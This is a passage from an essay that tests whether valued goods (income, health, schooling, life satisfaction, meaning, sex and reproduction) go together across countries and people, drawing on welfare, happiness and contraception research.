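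Part of the reason is saving. Singapore's income was 117 per cent of the American level but its welfare was 57 per cent, largely because Singaporeans consumed less than half of what they produced. Norway was also saving its oil money. Both countries may consume these savings later. But saving can't explain the life expectancy figures, which have a correlation of about −0.2 with income in the same ten economies.

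Ten hand-picked economies are weak evidence, and correlations usually shrink when the economies in a sample are similar. But these societies have the widest range of outcomes within reach, and among them income predicts life expectancy poorly.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990. The index scores each country from 0 to 1 on income, life expectancy and schooling, and takes the geometric mean of the three scores. In 1991 the economist Mark McGillivray asked whether it was "yet another redundant composite development indicator", and argued that it revealed little about differences between countries that income per person did not.

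The charge that the Human Development Index is redundant with income was embarrassing for UNDP. If true, it would support the threshold claim, because the index can be redundant only if health and schooling follow income closely. However, part of the agreement between the index and income is automatic, since income is one of the index's three components.

The index also shows little about countries with the highest incomes and most schooling, because it caps both measures. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020 technical notes* (2020) set the caps at $75,000 a year for income per person and 15 for average years of schooling. Liechtenstein, Qatar and Singapore were above the income cap. UNDP justifies that cap by saying that further income brings virtually no gain in wellbeing, but the index can't be used to test whether this is true because it ignores income above the cap.

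In 2006, Ranis, Stewart and Samman listed eleven categories of human development, including political freedom, social relations, working conditions, security and the environment, and looked for indicators of each. Where two indicators in a category largely duplicated each other, they dropped one, which left 39. They concluded that the Human Development Index could not substitute for this wider set. The index was also a worse guide to it in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, than in developing countries.

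Analysts found agreement partly because they had chosen goods that tend to rise together. Income, health and schooling are the all-purpose goods that Forethought's argument is about, and money buys health and schooling. One would expect these three to rise together even if friendship, freedom and meaning did not.

### Comparing positions instead of amounts

An average for each good can't show whether the same people do well on all of them. Decancq (2022), in *Cumulative Deprivation*, illustrates this with two islands where only Robinson and Friday live. On the first, Robinson scores 10 on one good and 80 on another, while Friday scores 90 and 20. On the second, Robinson scores 90 and 80, and Friday 10 and 20. The average and spread of each good are the same on both islands, but on the second, Friday is worse off than Robinson on both goods.

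Economists capture the difference with a copula. They replace each amount with a person's rank, such as the 20th or 90th percentile, and the copula describes how often ranks on different goods coincide. Changing the units or making the rich richer leaves the copula unchanged, because the ranks stay the same. A common summary is Spearman's rho, which is 0 if the goods are independent and 1 if everyone has the same rank on all of them.

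In *Measuring the Dependence Between Dimensions of Welfare*, Pérez and Prieto Alaiz (2016) calculated rho for the three components of the Human Development Index. Between 1980 and 2014, the average index rose from 0.543 to 0.694. Rho for all three components together stayed at about 0.81, while rho for the separate pairs changed more.

| Pair of goods | Spearman's rho, 1980 | Spearman's rho, 2014 |
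|---|---|---|
| Health and education | 0.885 | 0.802 |
| Health and income | 0.791 | 0.825 |
| Education and income | 0.737 | 0.831 |

(The 1980 figures cover 124 countries and the 2014 figures 187, so some of the change may come from the countries added.)

This evidence is still strong, and it is fairer than the 0.98 figure because no good is correlated with an index that contains it. The overall alignment of these goods across countries did not weaken over 34 years in which medicine, farming and communications all advanced. A country could still rank very differently on different goods. Equatorial Guinea ranked 15th from the bottom for life expectancy but 134th for income.

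### From countries to people

The alignment is much looser among individuals. In *Copula-based Measurement of Dependence Between Dimensions of Well-being*, Decancq (2009) followed 1,577 Russians from 1995 to 2003 and ranked them by household income, health and years of schooling. Rho for the three goods was 0.136 in 1995 and 0.210 in 2003. People who stayed in the survey throughout were slightly poorer and less healthy than the rest, but that could hardly explain why these figures are so far below 0.81.

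National averages hide most of the variation, because they combine people as different as a healthy labourer and a sickly professor. *Evolution of global inequality in well-being* (Decancq and Jordá, 2024) cites earlier research finding that differences within countries make up over 90 per cent of the world's inequality in health and education. Nobody has data on how income, health and education go together across the whole world's population, so Decancq and Jordá calculated results for a range of assumptions, from complete independence to perfect alignment.

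Under communism, healthcare and schooling in Russia were widely available and free. After the Soviet Union collapsed, access depended more and more on the ability to pay. Decancq had expected this to tie income, health and schooling more closely together, and the increase in Russia is consistent with that, though his study doesn't isolate the cause. If he is right, some of the co-variation between income and health comes from rules about who pays for what, and governments can reduce it by changing those rules, without any new technology.

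The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a person's standing in one sphere of life, such as wealth, shouldn't determine their standing in others, such as health or political influence. On this view, it is good for income and health to be independent across people, even though everyone would like both. A weaker correlation between the two therefore needn't mean that anyone has to give up one to get the other.

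### The bottom and the top

People who are badly off in one respect tend to be badly off in others. In *The risk of clustering of deprivations in Spain*, García-Gómez, Pérez and Prieto-Alaiz (2024) studied low income, material hardship and lack of work between 2009 and 2022. They found a considerable risk that people who ranked low on one would also rank low on the others. The risk rose after the Great Recession and did not fall when the economy recovered.

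Decancq's *Cumulative Deprivation* identifies the people affected by looking at each person's highest position. Someone in the 10th percentile for income, the 80th for health and the 45th for housing has a highest position of 80. If a person's highest position is low, all the others are low too. In Belgian data from 2016, Decancq found this kind of deprivation particularly likely among single women in Wallonia who had not finished secondary school.

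The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call a disadvantage "corrosive" if it brings on others. Someone who falls ill, for example, can lose their job and then be unable to pay the rent. Improvements can also lead to others. Decancq mentions an emergency housing programme in Buenos Aires that also improved residents' privacy, relationships and psychological health. Such links can cause people who have little to lose several goods together, but they may not apply to people who already have plenty.

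The threshold claim is mostly about the top end, where someone pushes a good as high as it will go, and there is much less evidence about that end. Decancq (2020), in *Measuring cumulative deprivation and affluence based on the diagonal dependence diagram*, defines "cumulative affluence", which is greater when more people hold top positions on every good, but does not estimate it. His Russian study found that alignment increased more among people with low positions than among those with high ones, although the comparison was sensitive to how finely he divided the ranks. *Monetary policy and the joint distribution of income and wealth* (2023) reports tail dependence between income and net wealth at the top in every euro-area country it covers, with stronger evidence for it at the top than at the bottom. But income and wealth are both forms of money, and high earners can turn one into the other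 by saving. None of these studies estimates tail dependence at the top for income, health and schooling together.

*Distribution of well-being*, an analysis by the Dutch statistics office CBS, gives a rougher count. It scores people in the Netherlands on nine outcomes, including income, health, housing, work and trust in others. In 2025, 21.9 per cent had at least seven favourable outcomes, 18.8 per cent had at least three unfavourable ones, and the other 59.3 per cent were in neither group.

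People had an average of 5.1 favourable outcomes out of nine. If the outcomes were independent, at most about 17 per cent of people would have seven or more, and at most 0.6 per cent would have all nine. In fact, 1.4 per cent had all nine. Even perfect alignment could not have raised this above 20 per cent, because a favourable income means one in the top fifth. Five or more unfavourable outcomes occurred in 3.3 per cent of people, compared with at most 0.7 per cent under independence. So good outcomes do cluster in the Netherlands, but the share of people with all or nearly all of them is far closer to what chance would produce than to what perfect alignment would. Some of the clustering is to be expected, because paid work and income are both among the outcomes, and paid work raises income.

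### Wealth as a common cause

Income might explain why health and education go together across countries, since governments and families with more money can buy more of both. In that case, the correlation would not show that either requires the other.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two goods go together among countries with similar positions on a third, so it gives a rough test of whether income explains the link between health and education. Calculated from the rank correlations in Pérez and Prieto Alaiz, the partial correlation between health and education, holding income constant, was about 0.73 in 1980 and 0.37 in 2014. It would be near zero if income explained the whole link, so something else also connects them. For instance, educated parents may look after their children's health better. But income accounted for much more of the link in 2014 than in 1980, at least among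 the countries with data. The calculation doesn't show whether income causes schooling or schooling causes income.

Individual countries give clearer evidence that health can rise without wealth. In Jones and Klenow's figures for 2007, Chile had 31 per cent of American income and a life expectancy of 78.5, slightly above America's 77.8. Vietnam had 6 per cent of American income and a life expectancy of 74.2. South Africa was nearly three times as rich as Vietnam, but its life expectancy was 51.

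Decancq and Jordá attribute much of the worldwide fall in infant deaths to vaccination, antibiotics, safer childbirth and clean water. Several of these are cheap enough that a poor country can now reach a life expectancy that even the richest countries once could not. This causally separates health from income, which is welcome because nobody has to lose by it.

### The same country over time

Goods usually rise together as a country grows richer, though a correlation across countries doesn't guarantee this. In the nine countries where Jones and Klenow could follow households over time, the correlation between income growth and welfare growth was 0.97. Longer lives typically added about a percentage point a year to welfare growth.

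Income and life expectancy rose in all nine countries, but working hours per person rose in seven, and so did inequality of consumption. In the United States, annual hours per person rose from 810 in 1984 to 889 in 2006. Jones and Klenow estimate that less leisure and more inequality together lowered annual growth in American welfare by 0.42 percentage points, to 3.1 per cent. They count housework and childcare as leisure, so part of the measured loss may come from people switching from unpaid to paid work, which many of them may have preferred.

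Botswana is the starkest case of income and health moving in opposite directions. From 1980 to 2007 its income per person grew by 6.27 per cent a year, one of the fastest rates in the world, to roughly five times its 1980 level. Over the same period life expectancy fell from 60.5 to 52.1 years because of AIDS. The economist Alwyn Young had pointed out that the epidemic might even raise output per worker, since each remaining worker would have more machines and land to use. AIDS could then raise incomes while shortening lives.

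No new technology caused this, so Botswana isn't a strong counterexample to the threshold claim. But it does show that two goods that are correlated across nearly two hundred countries can diverge for decades within one of them.

### Environment, safety and freedom

Jones and Klenow leave out the natural environment, crime, political freedom and years lived in poor health. Adding these would probably weaken the pattern. Two of the three countries above UNDP's income ceiling in 2020 were Qatar, where an emir rules, and Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959. Mexico's income per person was over three times Indonesia's in Jones and Klenow's data, yet Mexico has a far higher murder rate.

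The environment is a harder case for the threshold claim, because technology itself caused the conflict between values. The fuels that made people richer and kept them warm also damaged the environment, which they valued too. In 2020 UNDP published an experimental version of its Human Development Index that lowers countries' scores for carbon emissions and heavy use of materials. Norway, which had the highest score on the ordinary index, dropped 15 places.

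Warmth and clean air came into conflict in London long before anyone measured national income. Coal gave Londoners cheap heat but filled the air with smoke, and in 1661 the writer John Evelyn published a pamphlet asking Charles II to do something about it. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act almost three centuries later, in 1956, four years after a smog that killed thousands of people. The Act, together with gas and electric heating, allowed Londoners to both stay warm and breathe cleaner air.

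## Life satisfaction, positive emotion and meaning

Statisticians can measure happiness or a sense of meaning only by asking people how their lives are going, which they don't need to do for income or life expectancy. They ask in several ways.

| Measure | A typical question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | On which step of a ladder do you stand, if the top is the best possible life for you and the bottom the worst? | 0 to 10 |
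| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with life as a whole these days? | 0 to 10 |
| Daily emotion | Did you smile or laugh a lot yesterday? | Yes or no |
| Sense of meaning | How far do you agree that you understand your purpose in life? | 0 to 10 |
| Flourishing | Twelve questions on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial worries | Average, 0 to 10 |

The psychologist Hadley Cantril published the ladder in 1965. The World Happiness Report uses it to rank countries each year, with data from the Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people a year in most countries. The flourishing scale is part of the Global Flourishing Study, which VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Global Flourishing Study* with results from over 200,000 people in 22 countries. A combined score like this can hide differences between the things people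 value, because good friendships can offset bad health in the average. The separate questions are more useful here than the total.

### Among individuals

Psychologists often divide wellbeing into two kinds. Hedonic wellbeing is pleasure and satisfaction. Eudaimonic wellbeing, from Aristotle's word for living well, includes purpose, personal growth and good relationships. If people valued both and the two often diverged, we would expect to find many contented people whose lives lack meaning and many miserable people whose lives have it.

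*Different Types of Well-Being?* (Disabato and colleagues, 2016) estimated a correlation of 0.96 between hedonic wellbeing, which includes life satisfaction, and eudaimonic wellbeing, which includes meaning. The estimate came from questionnaires given to 7,617 people from 109 countries, and used a statistical model that removes the random error in individual questions. *Measuring Well-Being* (Goodman and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of 0.98 among 517 adults between ordinary subjective wellbeing and a scale that covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

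Baumeister and colleagues (2013) reached a different conclusion in *Some Key Differences Between a Happy Life and a Meaningful Life*. They surveyed 397 American adults and found that happiness and meaning correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7. When they held each constant to examine the other, people who got what they wanted and needed were happier, but their lives were hardly more meaningful. Worry, stress and giving to others rather than taking from them were all associated with more meaning and less happiness.

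These studies disagree less than they seem to. Holding happiness constant discards everything that happiness and meaning share, so Baumeister's contrasts describe only what is left over. Random error also lowers correlations between short questionnaires. If reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

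With a true correlation of 0.96 and two questions that each have a reliability of 0.64, the observed correlation would be 0.61. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for the link between satisfaction with life and the feeling that what one does is worthwhile, each measured with a single question in the Global Flourishing Study. So 0.61 and 0.96 could describe the same people, though the match doesn't prove that the two feelings are one trait.

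Other pairs in the same data are more weakly correlated. Satisfaction correlates at 0.69 with usual happiness, about 0.45 with good relationships, 0.42 with understanding one's purpose, 0.41 with physical health and 0.27 with the ability to give up happiness now for more later. All the correlations among the 13 questions are positive, so people who do well on one of these goods tend to do well on the others. But knowing only how satisfied a person was, you would often guess wrong about their health or sense of purpose.

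Even these figures may be too high, since the same person answers every question, usually in one sitting and in one mood. Some people also choose high numbers whatever the question. If this habit accounted for a fifth of the variation in answers to each of two otherwise unrelated questions, the answers would correlate at 0.2. The models that produced 0.96 and 0.98 remove random error but not a habit that affects every answer in the same direction, so what looks like a shared trait in their results might partly be this habit.

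The correlations also vary greatly between countries. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, calculated the correlations between satisfaction and the other flourishing questions within each of the 22 countries. The average correlation was 0.72 in Hong Kong, 0.67 in Japan and 0.60 in the United States, but only 0.27 in Tanzania and 0.24 in Kenya. These averages have a correlation of about 0.84 with the World Bank's figures for national income per person.

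Life satisfaction, positive emotion and meaning go together more closely in rich countries than in poorer ones. If the threshold claim were true, we would, if anything, expect the opposite, because people in rich countries have more technology and choice and so should find it easier to have one of these goods without the others. But the pattern may come from the surveys. Interviewers reached people in different ways in different countries, and if answers in poorer countries contained more random error, the correlations there would be lower even if the three goods went together just as closely in people's lives.

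### Which countries lead

Finland came first in the World Happiness Report's 2026 ranking, with an average of 7.76 on the ladder, followed by Iceland and Denmark. The report also ranks countries by how often people laugh, enjoy themselves and do interesting things. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the top ten countries in that second ranking are in Latin America, two in Southeast Asia, and one each in sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe.

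Alexander's example of the satisfied but gloomy Finn and the cheerful but dissatisfied Costa Rican no longer fits the data well. Costa Rica now ranks fourth on the ladder, the highest place any Latin American country has reached. Finland also does well on some emotions. According to Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?*, 75 per cent of Finns surveyed in 2024 had learned or done something interesting the day before, the third-highest share in the world, and only 5 per cent had felt a lot of anger. Denmark ranked first for enjoyment, at 93 per cent.

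Senegal is a better example. There, 91 per cent of people had smiled or laughed a lot, the second-highest share of any country, but 61 per cent had been in physical pain, and the country ranked 107th of 147 on the ladder. Positive experiences don't always go together either. Laos came third for smiling and laughing but second from last for being treated with respect. Kazakhstan had the least worry of any country but also one of the lowest shares of people who smiled or laughed.

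The measures agree much better at the very bottom of the rankings. Afghanistan has the lowest ladder score (1.45) and the fewest positive emotions, and it is among the five countries with the most negative emotions. This fits the earlier suggestion that disasters such as war destroy many goods at once.

Ranking countries by meaning gives yet another order. The table shows the ranks of six of the 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study. The ranks for meaning come from *Mapping Demographic Variations in Purpose and Meaning Across the World*, an analysis of the same survey.

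| Country | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Usual happiness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sweden | 2 | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| United States | 6 | 13 | 12 | 17 |
| Kenya | 19 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Egypt | 21 | 3 | 21 | 5 |
| Japan | 16 | 19 | 20 | 22 |

Across all 22 countries, the national averages for the ladder, satisfaction and happiness still correlate fairly well, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.69, about as high as among individuals. But the exceptions are large. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* puts Kenya second on the question about understanding one's purpose, with 8.51 out of 10, although Kenyans' average position on the ladder was only 5.51.

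### National income, flourishing and meaning

The measures differ most in how they relate to national income. Lomas and colleagues report that in the Global Flourishing Study, income per person correlated at 0.58 with the ladder, 0.05 with life satisfaction and −0.08 with happiness. These figures are imprecise because the study covers only 22 countries. The true correlation for satisfaction could plausibly lie between −0.38 and 0.46.

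The image of a ladder may make people think of money. Nilsson and colleagues (2024), whose work Padgett and colleagues cite, found that people answering the ladder question thought mainly about wealth and status, and less about things like relationships. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Global Flourishing Study's interviewers also reminded people of the ladder before the other questions, including the one on satisfaction.

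For flourishing, the relation with income turns negative. When VanderWeele and colleagues left out the two questions about financial worries, Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines had the highest averages, and Japan, Turkey and the United Kingdom had the lowest. These averages have a correlation of about −0.55 with income per person. The correlation weakens to about −0.3 when the financial questions are included, because people in rich countries worry less about paying their bills.

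VanderWeele and colleagues single out the negative relation between income and meaning as especially striking. Oishi and Diener had already found it in a 2014 article in *Psychological Science*. In Gallup data from 132 countries, people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, but less likely to say they felt their life had an important purpose or meaning. Across countries, satisfaction and meaning had a correlation of −0.33.

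*Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 1.2 million people in 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, also measures flourishing, but it uses different questions and gets different results. New Zealand, Ireland, Australia and Canada rank highest. On its 0 to 1 scale for purpose, New Zealand and Canada both score 0.81 and Indonesia scores 0.79. Indonesia does well in both studies, and it ranks tenth for flourishing here, far above its 89th place on the ladder. But whether rich countries as a group flourish less than others depends heavily on the survey questions.

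### Why individuals and countries differ

Satisfaction and meaning can go together among individuals yet move in opposite directions among countries. Religion helps show how. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of the research on meaning, notes that religious people are usually happier than their neighbours, while the most religious countries tend to be less happy than others. One explanation is that people turn to religion to cope with hardship. Hardship would then make a country both less satisfied and more religious, even though religious people within it cope better than their neighbours.

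Suppose that within every country, people report an extra half-point of satisfaction for each extra point of meaning. Suppose also that a poor, devout country averages 8 for meaning and 5 for satisfaction, while a rich, secular one averages 6 and 7. The poor country is less satisfied despite having more meaning, because poverty lowers satisfaction by more than the extra meaning raises it.

Differences between countries also account for little of the total variation. Lomas and colleagues estimate that nationality explains about 10 per cent of the variation in ladder answers, 8 per cent in satisfaction and 6 per cent in happiness. The rest is variation among people in the same country, so the relationships between these measures across individuals could easily differ from those across countries.

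*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* cites the correlation of −0.33 as evidence that pursuing happiness may leave people with less meaning. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) A correlation between national averages is weak support for this, because the trade-off would have to occur in people's lives, and happier individuals tend to find more meaning in theirs. A society might still trade meaning for happiness collectively, for instance by giving up tedious traditions that gave people a purpose, but testing this would require following societies over time.

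### The dispute over income and happiness

Economists have argued since the 1970s over a closely related question, whether people become happier as their countries grow richer. *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Richard Easterlin, 1974) noted that rich people are happier than poor people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier between 1946 and 1970, although their incomes had risen a great deal. Easterlin argued that people judge their income against other people's, so nobody feels better off when everyone's income rises.

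Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). With data from many more countries, they found that satisfaction rises by about the same amount with each doubling of income. The increase was similar whether they compared rich and poor people within a country or rich and poor countries, which suggested that comparison with others matters little. They also argued that Japan, a standard example of growth without rising happiness, appeared to fit that pattern partly because the survey's questions had changed. They accepted that the United States was an exception. Easterlin replied that happiness and income rise and fall together over a few years, in booms and recessions, but not over a decade or more.

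Recent figures partly support both sides. Of the 136 countries that Helliwell and colleagues compare, 79 had significantly higher ladder scores in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010, and 41 had lower ones. Many of the largest gains were in Central and Eastern Europe, where incomes grew quickly. But scores fell significantly in 15 Western industrial countries and rose in only four, although most of these countries also grew richer.

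A second dispute concerns whether money improves people's daily emotions as well as their overall judgement of their lives. In *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being* (2010), Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers from Americans. They found that ladder scores kept rising with income, but daily emotions improved only up to about $75,000 a year. Above that level, it seemed that Americans could become more satisfied with their lives without feeling any better, which would clearly separate the two goods statistically.

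Matthew Killingsworth (2021) found that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond $75,000. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then wrote *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They concluded that the levelling off was real but applied only to the least happy fifth or so of people. For them, higher income went with less misery up to about $100,000 and made little difference after that. Among everyone else happiness kept rising, and among the happiest people it rose faster at high incomes. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because they asked yes-or-no questions that most people answered favourably, which made it possible to distinguish unhappy people from the rest but not fairly happy people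 from very happy ones. The overall effect of income was small, at around five points on a 100-point scale between the poorest and richest groups.

Much of an apparent separation between satisfaction and emotion therefore disappeared when researchers used a finer scale. The Gallup World Poll also asks about emotions with yes-or-no questions, which is a reason for caution about a finding by Helliwell and colleagues. In their analysis of 155 countries, doubling income per person goes with about 0.2 extra points on the ladder but no significant change in positive emotions (laughter, enjoyment and interest). The analysis compares countries with the same levels of health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption, so it leaves out any effect that money has on emotions through those things, for example by giving people more freedom.

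### What people would give up happiness for

If people thought of happiness as the sum of everything they wanted, these measures would differ only in how well they captured the same goal. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and their co-authors tested whether people think of happiness this way by asking them what they would choose.

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012) reports a study in which about 2,700 people considered pairs of options, such as a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers agreed about 83 per cent of the time. But even when people expected to be equally happy with either option, they were more likely to choose the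 one they thought would give them more purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status.

These choices were hypothetical, so the economists also surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students predicted their happiness, life satisfaction and ladder score at each hospital. None of these predictions fully matched their rankings, though life satisfaction and ladder scores came closer than happiness did. Prestige, for example, counted for more in the rankings than in the predictions of happiness.

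*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014) listed 136 things that people might care about and asked some 4,600 Americans to choose between small improvements in them. Happiness and satisfaction received high weights, as did health, security, freedom, the wellbeing of one's family, and living according to one's values.

The results are hard to reconcile with the view that people want only happiness, although people may misjudge what will make them happy or give answers they think respectable, and a student who chooses a prestigious hospital might later regret it. The results also explain how the different things people value can look like one good in everyday life. If people prefer the happier option five times out of six, someone could go a long time without having to decide whether they wanted happiness or something else.

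None of these choices required new technology. Most would have made sense to people long ago, as would the choice between a late night and a good morning, so they aren't counterexamples to the threshold claim.

### Technology, religion and response style

Life satisfaction, cheerfulness and meaning are less closely correlated across countries than one would expect if they were a single good, and meaning may even fall as income rises. For this pattern to count against the claim that human values diverge only at capability levels we have not yet reached, technology would also have to have caused it.

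The simplest rival explanation is that people in different countries use the scales differently. Egypt ranked third of 22 countries for life satisfaction but second from last for both the ladder and happiness, and it is hard to imagine a life that would produce all three answers. VanderWeele and colleagues warn that translation, interview methods, the time of year and local habits of using a scale could all affect such comparisons.

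Two surveys suggest how large these effects can be. Gallup conducted the interviews for both the World Happiness Report and the Global Flourishing Study, and both included the ladder question. Indonesia averaged 5.62 in the first and 6.97 in the second, and Hong Kong averaged 5.57 and 6.85. The averages for Sweden and the United States matched to within about 0.1. The survey years overlapped but were not identical, though opinion is unlikely to have moved by more than a point in so short a time. By comparison, less than a point separates the first and twentieth countries in the World Happiness Report.

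Response style doesn't explain all the differences between countries. VanderWeele and colleagues find that Japan also scores low on questions with only two possible answers, so a habit of choosing numbers near the middle of the scale might explain some of its low scores, but not all of them. Lomas and colleagues cite a comparison of Sweden and Indonesia on 38 measures from the Gallup World Poll, many of them about fairly concrete matters. Sweden ranked first of about 145 countries for having enough money for shelter, and Indonesia 93rd. Indonesia ranked first for volunteering, and Sweden 109th. Helliwell and colleagues randomly split each country's respondents into two halves and used the answers of one half to predict the ladder scores of the other. The results hardly changed, so the moods of individual respondents can't be producing them, although a habit shared by a whole country still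 could.

Religion is a stronger candidate for explaining the gap in meaning between rich and poor countries. Oishi and Diener found that greater religiousness explained part of why people in poor countries report more meaning, even after allowing for education, birth rates and individualism. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who attended services more than once a week averaged 7.67 for flourishing, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. VanderWeele and colleagues think declining religion in rich countries may largely explain why material wellbeing and meaning have diverged.

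Technology could still have caused this indirectly, if it made countries rich and wealth made them secular. To test that, researchers would have to track how meaningful people find their lives in the same countries as those countries develop. The Global Flourishing Study follows the same people over time but began only in 2022, and Gallup's data on meaning cover countries at only one point in time.

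The surveys show that a wealthy country can rank high on life satisfaction, happiness and meaning at the same time. Israel and Japan have similar incomes per person, about $53,000 and $50,000, and access to much the same medicine, transport and communications. Of the 22 countries surveyed, Israel came first on the life satisfaction ladder, third for happiness and fifth for people understanding their purpose in life. Japan came 16th on the ladder, 20th for happiness and last for purpose.

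## Sex and reproduction: contraception and assisted conception

People have long wanted both sex and children. For most of history, a couple who had sex regularly would probably have children, even when they didn't want any. International surveys rarely show whether a technology separated two things people value. The contraceptive pill offers better evidence, because it went on sale in a known year and some American states let young women have it earlier than others.

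### What joined sex, pregnancy and children

Biology linked sex to pregnancy, and people who had a child were expected by law and custom to raise it. Neither link was absolute. Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, notes that couples had long limited births by marrying later, breastfeeding for longer, withdrawing or having less sex, and eventually by using condoms and diaphragms. Couples expected these methods to fail occasionally. Adoption let people raise children they had not conceived.

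Three developments of the late twentieth century loosened the links much further. One was in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which unites egg and sperm in a laboratory. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978.

| Link | Loosened in one direction | Loosened in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and pregnancy | The pill: sex without pregnancy | IVF: pregnancy without sex |
| Pregnancy and raising a child | Legal abortion: pregnancy without a child to raise | IVF with a surrogate: a genetic child without pregnancy |

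A woman could take the pill without a man's cooperation or knowledge, and she no longer had to deal with contraception during sex. The pill was also much more reliable than condoms or diaphragms. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) gives the yearly risk of pregnancy in typical use as 3 per cent for the pill, 12 per cent for condoms and 20 per cent for diaphragms. If those risks stay constant, a woman who is sexually active throughout a four-year medical course has an 11 per cent chance of becoming pregnant on the pill, 40 per cent with condoms and 59 per cent with a diaphragm.

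The Catholic Church holds that sex and procreation belong together, and it rejected both technologies for separating them. A 1968 papal encyclical told Catholics not to use the pill, and the Vatican condemned IVF in 1987. Before 1960, a Catholic couple who wanted a large family had little reason to ask whether they valued sex for itself or partly because it could lead to children. After that, couples who had lived in much the same way could find that they disagreed on this question, which is a conceptual separation. The pill also meant different things to different communities. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, points out that many Black Americans encountered it alongside forced sterilisation.

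IVF also separated two parts of motherhood that had always gone together, genetics and birth. Since the 1980s, one woman has been able to carry a child conceived from another's egg. English law treats the woman who gives birth as the mother. In 1993, when a surrogate and a genetic mother both claimed the same boy, the Supreme Court of California ruled for the genetic mother because she had intended to raise him.

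### The pill and American women's lives

The Food and Drug Administration approved the pill in 1960. Five years later, 41 per cent of married American women under 30 who used any contraception were taking it. But doctors could not legally prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in most states a woman was a minor until she turned 21. Some women got it by pretending to be engaged. From the late 1960s, states began to lower the age of majority, largely because of the Vietnam War draft, and to let "mature minors" consent to their own medical care.

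States changed these laws at different times and for reasons that had little to do with contraception, which created a natural experiment. Goldin and Katz compared how marriage changed across birth years in states that had relaxed their laws and states that had not. If early marriage declined more where young women had gained access to the pill, the pill probably caused the extra decline.

Among 60,714 college graduates born between 1935 and 1957, access to the pill at 18 reduced the share who married before 23 by about 2 percentage points, and access by 17 reduced it by about 3. The share fell by 8.7 points in total between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, so the pill would explain roughly a quarter to a third of the decline. The estimate depends somewhat on the controls used. When Goldin and Katz controlled for each state's abortion rate, it fell to about 1 point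 and was no longer statistically significant, but it recovered when they also controlled for existing trends in each state.

Goldin and Katz also found that access to the pill could explain 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points of a 1.7-point increase in the share of college-educated women who worked as lawyers or doctors. They suggest the pill helped even women who didn't use it, because as other people postponed marriage, a woman who spent her twenties in training still had plenty of potential husbands afterwards. But the evidence on careers comes from national averages for women of different ages, which makes it harder to rule out other causes, such as feminism and new laws against discrimination.

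Bailey used the same kind of comparison for women at all levels of education. She found that access before 21 increased the share of women aged 26 to 30 in the labour force by about 8 per cent, and reduced the chance of a first birth before 22 by 14 to 18 per cent.

The estimate for births was wrong. In *Erratum and Addendum*, Bailey (2009) explains that she had lost her code in a hard-disk failure and could not reproduce the result. Errors in the original had given one small group, women in the 1995 survey who had married more than once, a hundred times too much weight. Correcting them shrank the effect from 7–9 percentage points to 1–1.5. In a fuller analysis, first births were about 1 point lower between the ages of 18 and 21, with no difference at ages when the laws should not have mattered. The labour force figures came from a different survey and still stand, but Bailey acknowledged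 that the error cast doubt on her explanation that women worked more because they had children later.

### The pill or abortion?

Abortion became legal in five states around 1970 and nationwide in 1973, just as many young women were gaining access to the pill. *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (Myers 2012), a draft of a later article, argues that earlier studies confused the effects of the two. Those studies also disagreed about basic facts. Myers went back to the statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports, and found different dates for access to the pill than Goldin and Katz had in 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, D.C.).

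With the new dates, access to the pill had little or no effect on early marriage or motherhood, while access to abortion had a large effect. The table shows its estimated effect, in percentage points, on what women did before age 19.

| Outcome | Abortion legal, but minors need a parent's consent | Abortion legal, and minors can consent |
|---|---|---|
| Gave birth | −2.8 | −5.0 |
| Married | −4.1 | −5.5 |
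| Married while pregnant | −3.2 | −5.6 |

Myers thinks the pill had little effect on births because it led more teenagers to have sex. If it cut each sexually active teenager's risk of pregnancy by a third but raised the number of sexually active teenagers by half, the number of pregnancies would not change. In the published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), Myers concludes that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution, while abortion allowed large numbers of women to delay marriage and motherhood.

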